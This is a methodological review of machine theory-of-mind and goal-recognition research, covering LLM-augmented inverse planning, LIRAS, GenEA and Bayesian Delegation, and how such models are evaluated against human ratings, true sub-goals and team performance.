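In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model lists 20 hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

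In their first test, an agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, discovers that it is closed, and goes back to a Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined program, using GPT-4o, gave this explanation a probability of 48.4 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it gave 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent with a single prompt that led it through the reasoning. ReAct and Reflexion, two methods that prompt a model to reason repeatedly, gave 3.7 and 0.3 per cent. Both became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it finally ate.

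Every method in this comparison received the same 20 hypotheses, so the improvement came from how the program used them. A second study, with ten paths and seven language models, supports applying Bayes' rule outside the language model. The program's answers correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer for all seven models, reaching 0.94 with GPT-4o. When the language models applied Bayes' rule themselves, the correlation was significant for only three.

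The program has no planner, however, so its likelihoods are the language model's estimates of what an agent would do, and Bayes' rule can't correct errors in them. On a set of questions about people searching an apartment, the program answered 67.5 per cent correctly, compared with 34.0 for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 for people. But when the person in the scene had a false belief, it answered only 46.6 per cent correctly, little better than GPT-4's 42.7.

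Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) present LIRAS in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. The program uses a language model to turn written instructions into a formal model of the environment and the agent, including the agent's possible goals. The language model also reads the pictures square by square. An extended version of SIPS then plans for each possibility to compute the likelihoods and calculates the posterior.

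The researchers tested LIRAS on *Doors, Keys & Gems* with several sets of rules and compared it with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They also tested a reduced version in which the language model still wrote the formal model but then estimated the answer itself. The table gives each method's correlation with people's ratings, and the last column gives the correlation between the ratings of two halves of the participants.

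| Rules of the game | LIRAS | Reduced model | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Two keys open one door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A key can be reused | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A key opens a different-coloured door | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Two players work together | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The reduced model's results show that a good description of the task is not enough if the language model can't reason from it. LIRAS itself used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model that did poorly on its own.

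The comparison with o3 is closer. o3 did slightly better than LIRAS in two versions of the game, but much worse when keys were reusable. In one scene, the agent walks past nearby blue keys to get one further away. If each key opens only one door, this suggests the agent wants gem B, because the nearer keys would have been better for the other gems. If keys are reusable, the distant one could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. o3 reversed this pattern, rating the two gems about equal when keys were single-use and favouring B when they were reusable.

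LIRAS's task was easier than that of an observer in an unfamiliar kitchen. The instructions explained the rules and listed the possible actions, and the question named the four gems, so the language model mostly had to translate a given list of goals. Since 2025, OpenAI and others have released stronger models than o3, which may handle such rule changes better.

### Missing actions

Observers also need a list of actions the agent could have taken instead. In the corridor, if an observer forgets that the cook could have stepped right and compares stepping left only with staying still, the step favours the tomato by 3.7 to 1 instead of 13.5 to 1.

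*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* uses a language model to generate these alternatives, typically two to four. If two people bite from the same burrito, for example, they could have fetched a knife or left without eating. In separate prompts, the language model rates each action for how well it satisfies the people's goal, how much effort it takes and how much physical or emotional vulnerability it involves. A fixed probabilistic model then uses these ratings to infer how much the pair wanted the food or how close they are.

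The researchers compared this model's predictions with people's judgements in six experiments with 1,554 participants. Across the three pairs of experiments, the predictions correlated with average changes in people's beliefs at 0.987 to 0.991, close to the human ceiling of about 0.997. A reduced model that ignored the discomfort of close contact couldn't explain why the same action meant different things for friends and strangers. But all versions used the same lists of alternatives, so the experiments mainly support the theory of relationships. The researchers didn't test whether people think of the same alternatives as the language model.

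### An open list of meals

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone make a meal after hearing a vague preference, such as "something sweet and healthy". A language model proposes possible meals as candidate goals, scores how well each fits the person's words and actions, and adds or removes meals as the person continues.

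This approach relies less on explicit inference than LIRAS does. The program doesn't compute each meal's likelihood by working out how a person would plan it. It does search several actions ahead to choose how to help, but language models score those actions too. If the probability is spread over many meals and the robot hasn't interrupted recently, it asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It uses Bayes' rule to choose the question, estimating how much the possible answers would reduce its uncertainty.

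The researchers ran 967 simulated collaborations, in which the person made one of 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. When the robot couldn't ask questions, its first guess was correct at 57.5 per cent of time steps, barely better than a language model alone (56.4 per cent) or a method that used only dialogue (56.7 per cent). However, its top three guesses included the right meal 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87 to 90 per cent for the other two methods, and it took far fewer unnecessary actions. When it asked an average of about two questions per meal, its first guess was correct 75.2 per cent of the time.

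Giving the robot a list of all 30 recipes raised its accuracy to 62.5 per cent without questions, but lowered it from 75.2 to 64.0 per cent with them. The drop is surprising, since a complete list should make the task easier. It may have occurred because a general description of a meal is more likely to be counted as correct than a choice of one exact recipe. Accuracy reached 95.0 per cent when the robot could ask questions and also had many examples of how to carry out each recipe. Knowing what actions to expect seems to have mattered more than having the names of the meals.

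These simulated people made no mistakes and kept the same goal throughout. Ghose and colleagues also tried the system with three people and a real robot, which took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each action. In both settings, they measured how well the robot identified the whole meal, so the results don't show how well it would recognise a sub-goal such as fetching a plate.

### Letting a language model infer the goal directly

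A language model that can propose goals and judge which actions fit them may not need a separate planner or calculation. Inferring the goal directly saves researchers from writing a formal model for every new task and avoids errors in that model. The language model can also use clues that nobody thought to include in a formal model.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with video. One model watches a scene and proposes possible intentions, and a second chooses from the top five. The researchers trained both models on examples with known answers. Without an explicit planner, the system achieved up to 80 per cent accuracy on video-understanding tests, matching human performance. This is strong evidence that learned knowledge can be sufficient when scenes resemble the training data. However, the method assumes that the person isn't being deceptive or pursuing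 an unattainable goal, and in both cases an observer's account of the agent matters a lot. The second model also can't choose an intention that the first one left out.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use additional evidence well. The researchers gave four models formal descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, a list of possible goals, and some of an agent's actions. The models received no examples or special training. The researchers compared them with a program that scores each goal by the share of its landmarks already observed. Landmarks are actions that every plan for a goal must include.

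A method could return several goals if they tied for first place. Accuracy is the percentage of problems where the true goal was among those returned. Precision is the chance that a goal picked at random from those returned is the true one, so it also depends on how many were returned.

| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with 10% of actions | Precision with all actions |
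|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |

The study's best evidence for direct inference comes from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When given every action, it nearly matched the landmark program's accuracy and had higher precision. Its accuracy was higher than the landmark program's when given only a tenth of the actions, but this is misleading because it returned an average of 4.9 goals while the landmark program returned 1.3. If both had to choose one goal, the landmark program would be right more often.

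The other models' results are reasons for caution. GPT-4o was no more accurate with all the actions than with a tenth of them. It sometimes identified a relevant block in its explanation but didn't take it into account in its scores. GPT-5.4 improved with more evidence, but sometimes settled on one goal too soon. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned no answer and reached only 24.5 per cent accuracy when given all the actions.

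Some of these differences may reflect how much the models reasoned before answering. The prompt told them to give scores first and explanations afterwards, but GPT-OSS generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short units of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so it probably reasoned much more before giving its scores. GPT-5.4 might do better if it had to reason first, and Gusmão and colleagues propose testing this. Generating more text isn't enough by itself, since Qwen generated even more than GPT-OSS. The researchers also gave every model a list that contained the true goal, so no model had to come up with a goal that was missing from the list.

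## Comparing a model's inferences with people's ratings

Researchers usually test a model of sub-goal inference by showing people the same scenes, asking them how likely each candidate sub-goal is, and correlating the model's probabilities with the average ratings. The warehouse model reached a correlation of 0.973 in this kind of test, while Bayesian Delegation reached 0.779 at best. A correlation also depends on the scenes, the answer options and how much people agree with one another, so the higher figure doesn't show that the warehouse model is better.

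### The kitchen experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $0.80 each for 10 to 15 minutes. Participants first answered two practice questions to check that they understood the instructions. The researchers analyzed responses only from the 45 people who passed.

The main part had 15 questions about six scenes, each with two cooks. Participants saw the recipe, a picture of the kitchen with dotted lines showing the cooks' paths so far, and a list of the sub-tasks that could start next. They used sliders to rate how likely each possible way of dividing the work was. In one practice question, for example, the only sub-task that can start is plating the tomato, so the three sliders cover the blue cook plating it while the red cook does nothing, the reverse, and both cooks plating it together. The model's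 formal definition gives every cook a sub-goal, so the researchers presumably extended it to cover idle cooks.

The sliders ran from "not likely at all" (0) to "certainly" (1). Each person made 51 ratings, an average of 3.4 per question. The researchers converted each person's ratings into probabilities that add up to 1, then averaged them across people.

This conversion loses some information. Someone who sets three sliders to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 ends up with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and so does someone who sets them to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second person may have thought that none of the options was likely, but this can't be recovered from the converted ratings. The check on understanding may also have affected the results, because its practice questions were about what the cooks were doing. The researchers may therefore have excluded some people who understood the instructions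 but interpreted the cooks' movements differently.

In some scenes, it is clear who is doing what. In one with the *Tomato* recipe, the model assigned much more probability to one allocation than to the others, and people favoured the same one. The *Tomato+Lettuce* scene in which the left-hand cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter is more ambiguous. The model's prior didn't match people's first ratings of this scene, but the cooks' later actions had corrected the mismatch by the end.

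### What the correlations measure

In the 2020 conference paper, Wang and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced models that never update their probabilities. One keeps the prior based on distance, and the other gives every allocation the same probability. A later version of the study adds three more models for comparison. One starts from equal probabilities but updates them. Another rules out any allocation in which the cooks share a sub-goal. The last, a "greedy" model, assumes that each cook does whatever that cook can finish soonest, regardless of the other.

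| Model | Conference paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 0.732 | 0.779 |
| Same prior, no updating | 0.639 | 0.686 |
| Equal prior, with updating | not tested | 0.689 |
| Equal prior, no updating | 0.291 | not tested |
| No shared sub-goals | not tested | 0.556 |
| Greedy | not tested | 0.172 |

A correlation, r, measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in people's ratings that a straight-line relationship with the model's probabilities explains. This share is about 54, 41 and 8 per cent for the three models in the conference paper.

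The prior accounts for much of the fit. A model that uses no information about the cooks' actions, and only treats them as more likely to bring together objects that are close to each other, explains 41 of the full model's 54 per cent. Including the cooks' actions adds only 13 percentage points.

The later version makes the actions look more important. The model that updates from an equal prior explains about 47 per cent of the variance, as does the model with an informative prior that never updates. Combining the informative prior with updates explains 61 per cent. The prior and the actions must therefore provide largely the same information, probably because the cooks in these scenes often do the job they can finish soonest. This is why adding the actions improves the fit much more when the model has no useful prior. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need more scenes in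 which a cook passes over a quick job to do a slower one.

Ruling out shared sub-goals lowers the share from 61 to 31 per cent. The restricted model gives zero probability to every option in which the cooks work together, so its poor fit suggests that people often considered those options plausible.

It may seem odd that the model with an equal prior and no updating has any correlation with people at all, since it can't tell one option from another. The reason is that the questions have different numbers of options. If a question has k options, this model gives each one a probability of 1/k. People's converted ratings for the question add up to 1, so they also average 1/k. It follows that

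r² = (variance of 1/k across the 51 options) / (variance of people's average ratings)

The model's 8 per cent is therefore entirely due to the number of options in each question. Every model whose probabilities add up to 1 benefits in the same way. The greedy model's 0.172 is lower than 0.291, which suggests that its choices among the options added more noise than information.

Both versions describe 45 people, six scenes and 51 ratings, so the rise from 0.732 to 0.779 seems to come from changes to the model rather than from new participants. Between the two versions, the researchers changed the prior from distance to estimated cost and raised β from the 0.9 used in the conference simulations to 1.3.

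### How precise the figures are

Wang and colleagues give the correlations without confidence intervals. If the 51 ratings were independent, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.732 would run from about 0.57 to 0.84. But the ratings for each question add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and only 36 are free to vary. With 36 points, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.85.

Even this is probably too narrow, because several questions show successive moments of the same scene and so share much of the cooks' path. If the model happens to suit one scene, it will probably do well on all the questions about it. Six scenes are too few to estimate precisely how the model would do in a new one.

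The comparison between models is uncertain too. Whether 0.732 is reliably higher than 0.639 depends on how similar the two models' predictions are, because both correlations use the same ratings. If the predictions correlate with each other at 0.8, a standard test that treats the 51 ratings as independent gives a p-value of about 0.14, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in seven. At 0.9, the p-value falls to about 0.04. The conference paper doesn't report this correlation, so we can't tell from its figures alone whether updating improved the fit.

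### The effect of fitting β

Wang and colleagues say the model was "never trained on human data", but they report in the appendix that they optimised β on the data from this experiment. Both statements can be true only if training means something like teaching a neural network from examples. The researchers didn't use people's answers to build the planner, but they did use them to choose β, which sets how strongly each action counts. Raising β from 0.9 to 1.3 more than doubles the odds that a single step in the corridor gives.

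Fitting one parameter can only slightly inflate a correlation based on 51 ratings. The usual adjustment for a single parameter lowers the share of variance explained from 60.7 to 59.9 per cent. This adjustment doesn't account for the change of prior between the two versions, which would act like another fitted parameter if people's ratings influenced it.

The choice of β may matter more for the comparison with the reduced models. The appendix gives a single value for all of them. The model with an equal prior relies entirely on the cooks' actions, so it might fit people's ratings better with a different β. If so, its 0.689 understates how much the actions alone can explain, and the informative prior contributes less than the comparison suggests. The model that never updates doesn't use β, so it isn't affected.

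The researchers could have avoided both problems by choosing β separately for each model from five of the scenes, predicting the ratings for the sixth, and repeating this until each scene had been left out once. No rating would then have helped to set the β used to predict it.

### High correlations with wrong answers

Even a precise correlation leaves out things a teammate would care about. Suppose people give four allocations the average ratings in the table below, and three models predict these ratings.

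| Allocation | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Both tomato | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Both lettuce | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| *Correlation with people* | | *0.98* | *1.00* | *0.70* |

Model A has a correlation of 0.98 with people's ratings but chooses the wrong allocation. If cook 2 acted on that choice, it would help with the tomato when people would expect it to chop the lettuce.

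Model B's probabilities correlate perfectly with people's ratings but are badly calibrated to them. People rate two of the allocations as unlikely, while Model B gives all four almost equal probability. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same if all the model's probabilities move proportionally closer to their average. Model C has the lowest correlation. It gives its highest probability to the allocation people rate most likely, but that probability is far too high.

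The kitchen study provides some evidence that the model's top choice matches people's. The researchers report that when the model was much more confident in one allocation than in the rest, people also favoured that allocation. They published charts of the model's and people's probabilities for every scene, but a count of how often the two agreed across all 15 questions would have made this easier to judge.

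Options that are easy to rule out can also make a poor model look good. Suppose only two options are plausible, and people give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation across these two options is −1. Adding eight impossible options, which both people and the model give a probability of zero, raises the correlation to 0.90. This effect raised the correlations in the warehouse study. The kitchen questions had far fewer options, which helps to explain why their correlations were lower.

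Averaging people's ratings hides disagreement between them. Suppose half the participants were sure the cook in the ambiguous scene was passing the tomato across, and the other half were sure the cook was about to chop the lettuce. The average rating would be 0.5 for each sub-goal, and a model that gave 0.5 to each would fit perfectly, although no participant was undecided. Nakahashi and Yamada found individual differences when they fitted their models to each person separately.

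### How well people predict one another

Wang and colleagues conclude that their model's inferences are similar to those of human observers. To judge how similar they are, we need to know how well some people's ratings predict other people's. If participants disagree widely, even a perfect model of the average person can't predict the ratings well.

Researchers usually estimate this human ceiling by dividing the participants into two random groups, averaging the ratings in each group and correlating the averages. They repeat this with many random divisions. The result slightly understates what a model can achieve, because each half has fewer people than the full sample and so gives a noisier average. If the halves correlate at r, the highest correlation that a model can be expected to reach with the full average is

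ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

This explains how LIRAS could have a correlation of 0.79 with people in the basic version of the key-and-gem game when the two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.78. Its performance wasn't superhuman, because the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.94 for correlation with the full average, and the model was about 0.15 below that.

The kitchen papers don't report how well one half of the participants' ratings predicted the other half's, but a rough calculation suggests that the ceiling was high. If individual ratings of the same option had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a lot of disagreement, the average of 45 people would have a standard error of less than 0.04. If the averages for different options had a standard deviation of 0.15, the ceiling would be about 0.97. On these assumptions, most of the variance that Bayesian Delegation failed to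 explain reflects real differences between the model and people rather than noise.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) measured the human ceiling and compared more than averages. Their participants read about sports tournaments and inferred how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried in a particular match, and who would win the next one. The task resembles inferring sub-goals because people had to infer hidden causes from a few observed results. In one story, for example, Peyton loses three matches in a row, each with a different partner.

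The model in this study has two stages. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, reads the story and writes a small probabilistic program that describes how strength, effort and anything else relevant affect the result. A standard algorithm then uses the program to calculate the answers. Wong and colleagues compared this two-stage model with Llama-3.1-70B alone, answering either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning.

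Participants answered each question by clicking on a scale five times, which let them express uncertainty that a single slider position can't show. Someone who was certain could put all five clicks in one place, while someone who thought an athlete had tried either very hard or hardly at all could put some at each end.

The researchers compared averages using r², and whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose half the clicks are at 10 and half are at 90, while a model puts all its probability at 50. Both averages are 50, but all the probability has to move 40 points, so the distance is 40.

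In three experiments, 78, 80 and 20 people gave judgements. Participants in the first got a detailed explanation of how each sport worked, and those in the second got little of this. The third added comments that other participants had written, for example that an athlete had just had an energy drink or had pulled a muscle. To find the human ceiling, the researchers divided the participants in half 1,000 times and applied both measures to the two halves.

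On average, the program-writing model's inferences agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. The model generally fitted the ratings better than the language model alone, and its lead was largest in the third experiment, where the comments introduced things the original descriptions hadn't mentioned. For biathlon, the two approaches fitted about equally well.

The distributions also showed differences that did not appear in the averages. People tended to cluster their clicks around a few definite answers. The program-writing model usually favoured the right part of the scale, but its answers were smoother and more uncertain. The language model on its own gave sharply peaked answers, as people did, but sometimes put the peaks in the wrong place. It often gave too much weight to a surprising result. For example, it might rate an athlete who usually won as weak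 after a single loss.

Matching the human ceiling was a fairly easy test in this study because people's answers varied a lot, which made the ceiling imprecise. The model's answers also varied too little between the first two experiments. They were almost the same in both, whereas people's answers about canoe racing changed noticeably when they no longer had the detailed explanation.

The Wasserstein distance is less suitable for the kitchen questions because it needs a scale on which some answers are closer together than others, and there is no set distance between chopping a tomato and plating one. Wong and colleagues also checked their results with the total variation distance, which doesn't need a scale. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the imaginary models in the table of allocations, the distance from people's ratings is 0.05 for Model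 A, 0.28 for Model B and 0.35 for Model C. Model B no longer looks perfect, but Model A still comes out best even though it chooses the wrong allocation. Researchers who care about what an assistant would do therefore need to report the top choice as well.

Wong and colleagues originally included a fourth sport, synchronised diving, but removed it because participants seemed confused and agreed very little with each other. This was reasonable, since a model can't be expected to predict ratings that are mostly noise. But they decided this after seeing the answers, and a reader can't easily judge how much such decisions affect a result.

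### Setting the rules in advance

Researchers can reduce this problem by preregistering a study, or publishing their methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) preregistered all three of its experiments. It tests GenEA, a model that plans with a simulated body. To explain how someone rearranges blocks, GenEA computes which blocks each hand could pick up, how the arms would move, and how the blocks would then fall or shift. Plans that use less energy are more probable, much as actions with a higher Q are more probable in the kitchen.

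The first experiment had 36 trials based on 17 different arrangements of blocks. In some trials, participants answered a question about the agent's goal. In others, they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken. The researchers collected data from 83 people and excluded 23 who gave inconsistent answers to repeated trials in which only the colours of the blocks had changed, leaving the planned sample of 60.

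GenEA gave both final arrangements the same prior, so, unlike the result for Bayesian Delegation, its correlation of 0.88 with the average ratings does not depend on an informative prior.

The researchers also made the test harder by correlating how strongly people and the model preferred whichever option most people had chosen. Suppose people put the slider at 90, 80, 20 and 10 in four trials, and a model puts it at 80, 90, 10 and 20. The ordinary correlation is 0.96, only because both favour the same side every time. When the answers are converted to strength of preference for the majority's option, people's become 90, 80, 80 and 90, and the model's become 80, 90, 90 and 80. The correlation is now −1, because the model is more confident where people are less confident. A correlation of 0.88 on this measure therefore means that GenEA captured how strong people's preferences were.

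The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling their participants. This method estimates how much the result would vary with different people, but not with different block arrangements. If the 17 arrangements are treated as a random sample, the interval around 0.88 is about 0.69 to 0.96. Narrowing this interval much would require testing more arrangements rather than more people.

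A preregistered rule can still be a poor one. In the second experiment, participants judged whether an agent had used one hand or two to rearrange the blocks in 22 trials. In three of these, only one block had moved. The researchers excluded 13 of the 73 participants for not answering "one hand" clearly enough in those three trials, but they also included the trials in the final correlation of 0.93. The remaining participants were bound to agree with the model in those trials, which probably raised the figure a little. Since the researchers published the rule beforehand, they can't have chosen it because it improved the result.

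### Stronger rivals and other kinds of evidence

Comparing a full model with a reduced one isolates the contribution of one component, but it doesn't rule out a completely different explanation. For instance, people might not simulate a body, and might just choose the action that leaves the fewest blocks to move or the final arrangement closest to the current one. The GenEA researchers included both rules in their preregistration. They also tested a reduced model that planned the arm movements but ignored gravity, and ChatGPT 5.0, which saw the same pictures as the participants. In the first experiment, GenEA's correlation with people's ratings was significantly higher than that of every alternative.

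The comparison with ChatGPT is out of date. The researchers used the model in February 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. They also asked it to reply with only a number from 1 to 100 in this experiment, without writing out its reasoning. The result doesn't show that people's judgements require a structured simulation, or that current language models would do worse than GenEA.

GenEA's parameter κ works like β, setting how quickly a plan becomes less probable as its cost rises. The researchers used 3.1 in the first experiment and 3.5 in the second. They also tried many other values, and GenEA had a higher correlation than the model without gravity at all of them. Reporting results for a range of values is a simple way to check that a model's lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of value, and the kitchen researchers could have done the same for β.

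The researchers also recorded people's response times without telling them. If people weigh up the evidence for each option until one is clearly ahead, they should answer faster when the evidence strongly favours one option. GenEA's measure of how strongly the evidence favoured one option was the difference between the total probabilities of the plans for the two options. People tended to answer faster when this difference was larger, with a correlation between the difference and response time of −0.54 in the first experiment and −0.59 in the second.

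Response times are a useful additional test because two models can predict the same ratings but differ on which questions should be hard. The evidence from this study is modest, though. The correlations explain 29 and 35 per cent of the variance in response times, and with 17 arrangements, the confidence interval around −0.54 runs from about −0.81 to −0.08. Almost any theory would also predict that people take longer over difficult questions, so comparing models is more informative than the correlation alone. GenEA predicted response times better than people's own ratings did in both experiments, but it did better than the model without gravity only in the first.

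Researchers can also compare scenes that differ in a single detail. In two of the GenEA trials, the blocks start in the same positions and the agent has the same two possible first actions, but the final arrangement differs. In one trial, moving the yellow block lets the black block fall into the right place. People's ratings and GenEA's inferences both slightly favored the one-handed action in that trial and strongly favored the two-handed action in the other. In a third trial, the researchers tilted the black block further so it would no longer fall into place, and both again strongly favored the two-handed action.

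The third experiment used this method more systematically. Participants rated how difficult it would be for an agent to cross a row of platforms, and GenEA's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with their average ratings. Seven pairs of trials differed only in that some of the platforms were wood in one trial and stone in the other. Wooden platforms are lighter and so more likely to topple. On average, both people and GenEA rated the wooden versions harder to cross, while the model without gravity rated the two versions the same.

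## Checking against the agent's actual sub-goal and the help it makes possible

Researchers can also test a model without human ratings. They can check whether it infers the sub-goal that actually drove the agent's actions, or let a program act on the model's inferences and measure whether the team does better. A model that matches people's ratings could fail either test, since people sometimes make the same mistake, as most did with "chump" in the spelling game.

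To check an inferred sub-goal, researchers need a recording of the agent and must also know what it was trying to do. This is easy with a programmed agent, because researchers choose its goal and can look up the sub-goal it is pursuing at each step. They can also assign a person's final goal, but the person still chooses the steps. Asking about those steps during the task interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Otherwise, researchers have to reconstruct the sub-goal from what the person did next, for instance by labelling every move before a tomato is chopped as "chop the tomato". This method mislabels moves towards a sub-goal that the person later abandons. If a cook heads for the lettuce, then changes their mind and chops the tomato, an observer who correctly inferred the lettuce would be marked wrong.

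Measuring the team's performance avoids this problem, so it works equally well with people and programs. But it needs a live partner, because a recorded cook can't respond to help.

### Accuracy when actions are missing

In the standard version of the accuracy test for goal recognition, researchers use a planner to produce a plan for a known goal, keep a set percentage of its actions, and give these to the program with a list of possible goals. Accuracy should rise with the percentage because, as Gusmão and colleagues explain, fewer goals remain consistent with the evidence. If accuracy stays flat, as it did for one of the older programs in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025), the program is probably making little use of the actions.

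Tests that show the same percentage of a plan can differ in which actions they show. At 20 per cent, some show the first fifth of the plan, which is what a teammate would see early in a task. Others show a random fifth of the whole plan, which may include an action near the end that makes the goal obvious.

"Accuracy" also has two meanings. Gusmão and colleagues count the problems in which the true goal is among those the program returns. The 2025 study counts every goal that the program correctly accepts or rejects. Suppose there are 20 possible goals and a program always returns a single wrong one. It wrongly accepts that goal and rejects the true one, but correctly rejects the remaining 18. Its accuracy is therefore 0 per cent by the first definition and 90 per cent by the second.

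A program can fail because it ranks the candidates badly or because it never considers the right one. Zhang and colleagues' results for the kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals allow us to separate these. Their program first finds up to five meals that fit the observed actions and then ranks them:

| Share of the plan completed | True meal among the five (%) | True meal ranked first (%) | Ranked first when among the five (%) |
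|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 10.5 | 47 |
| 40% | 72.9 | 44.0 | 60 |
| 60% | 99.8 | 75.5 | 76 |
| 80% | 100.0 | 80.3 | 80 |

The last column is the third column divided by the second. At the first stage, the program missed the true meal altogether in more than three quarters of cases, so better ranking could have helped only a little. By the 60 per cent stage, nearly all its errors were in the ranking.

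### When one planner writes the test

An agent can often reach a goal in several equally good ways, but a planner may consistently favour one of them. If every test plan chops the tomato before the lettuce, a program that predicts this order will do better on the test than with a cook who prefers the reverse. The optimal plans in Zhang and colleagues' test created a related bias in favour of the earlier program.

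Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) that this problem affects all existing goal-recognition datasets. They generated five plans for each goal and gave a landmark-based program some of the actions from each plan. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "draw", and the other possible goals include "raw". When the researchers removed half the actions from each plan at random, the program identified "draw" from only one plan in five. This case is hard because "raw" is a sub-goal of "draw", which the agent has to build before it can add the "d". Without that last move, the remaining actions may fit both words.

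The researchers then scored the program according to how many of the five plans it had to get right. They used the second definition of accuracy and also measured precision, the share of returned goals that were correct.

| Actions observed | Accuracy, at least one plan (%) | Accuracy, all five (%) | Precision, at least one plan (%) | Precision, all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 76 | 57 | 13 |
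| 30% | 96 | 85 | 78 | 35 |
| 50% | 98 | 91 | 90 | 54 |
| 70% | 99 | 96 | 95 | 77 |
| 100% | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 |

When the program had observed few actions, its success on one plan was a poor guide to its success on the others. Precision shows this far more clearly than accuracy, which stays high because it also counts every goal the program correctly rejects.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compare these results with the program's accuracy on the older dataset, which was 85 per cent with a tenth of the actions and 95 per cent with half. They conclude that the program benefits from planner bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Accuracy is lower than on the old dataset if the program has to succeed on all five plans, but higher if it has to succeed on only one. Even without any bias, a program with an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each plan would get all five right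 only 33 per cent of the time.

The last row of the table also suggests that differences between the plans alone have little effect on precision, which falls by only two points when the program sees every action. When it sees fewer actions, the five versions differ both in the plan and in which actions the researchers happened to remove. To separate these effects, the researchers could remove different random sets of actions from a single plan and see how much the results vary. All five plans also came from one planner, so the test doesn't show how well the program would work with an agent that plans differently. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest using more diverse planners in future.

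### A helper in the warehouse

Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether inferring sub-goals helps a team by adding a helper to their simulated warehouse. A worker chooses a destination and one of the lists of items that go there, then sets off. The helper knows neither the destination nor the list, but it has watched earlier trips and learned which lists are likely. It combines this knowledge with the worker's path so far:

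P(item needed | path so far) ∝ sum over destinations and lists with that item of P(path so far | list, destination) × P(list | earlier trips)

The earlier trips therefore act as a prior, and the present path provides the likelihood. Once the probability of an item passes a threshold, the helper shows the worker which item it will fetch and sets off. The worker drops that item from its own plan and takes the best remaining route. If no item's probability passes the threshold, the helper does nothing.

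A completed delivery scored 100 points, minus 2 for each action, so saving the worker a six-step detour was worth 12 points. The researchers ran 99 deliveries for each set of inferences and repeated the test five times for each arrangement of lists. To show the least and the most that inference could contribute, they compared the helper with one that never helped and one that already knew the correct sub-goals. After seeing only a few earlier trips, the helper scored almost as well as the one that knew the sub-goals. Helpers based on the simpler models from the rating experiment generally did worse, and their scores varied much more with the trips they had seen.

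This is good evidence that the inferences were useful, although the researchers report the team's score, not how often the helper chose the right item. The task was also forgiving. Workers always took the best route, the helper had only three items to choose from, and the workers planned around its choice. The score seems to count only the worker's actions, so fetching the wrong item may have hurt it only by wasting the chance to help.

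### Bayesian Delegation in nine settings

Wang and colleagues tested Bayesian Delegation with the three recipes in three kitchens. The first kitchen is open, the second has a narrow gap between its halves, and the third has a counter that completely separates the cooks. They ran each of the nine combinations 20 times with different random seeds. In the first test, all the cooks in a team used the same model. The table gives the average number of time steps, with standard errors, and the average number of shuffles, which are actions that undo the previous one.

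| Model | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Shuffles, two cooks | Shuffles, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 ± 1.4 | 34.5 ± 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
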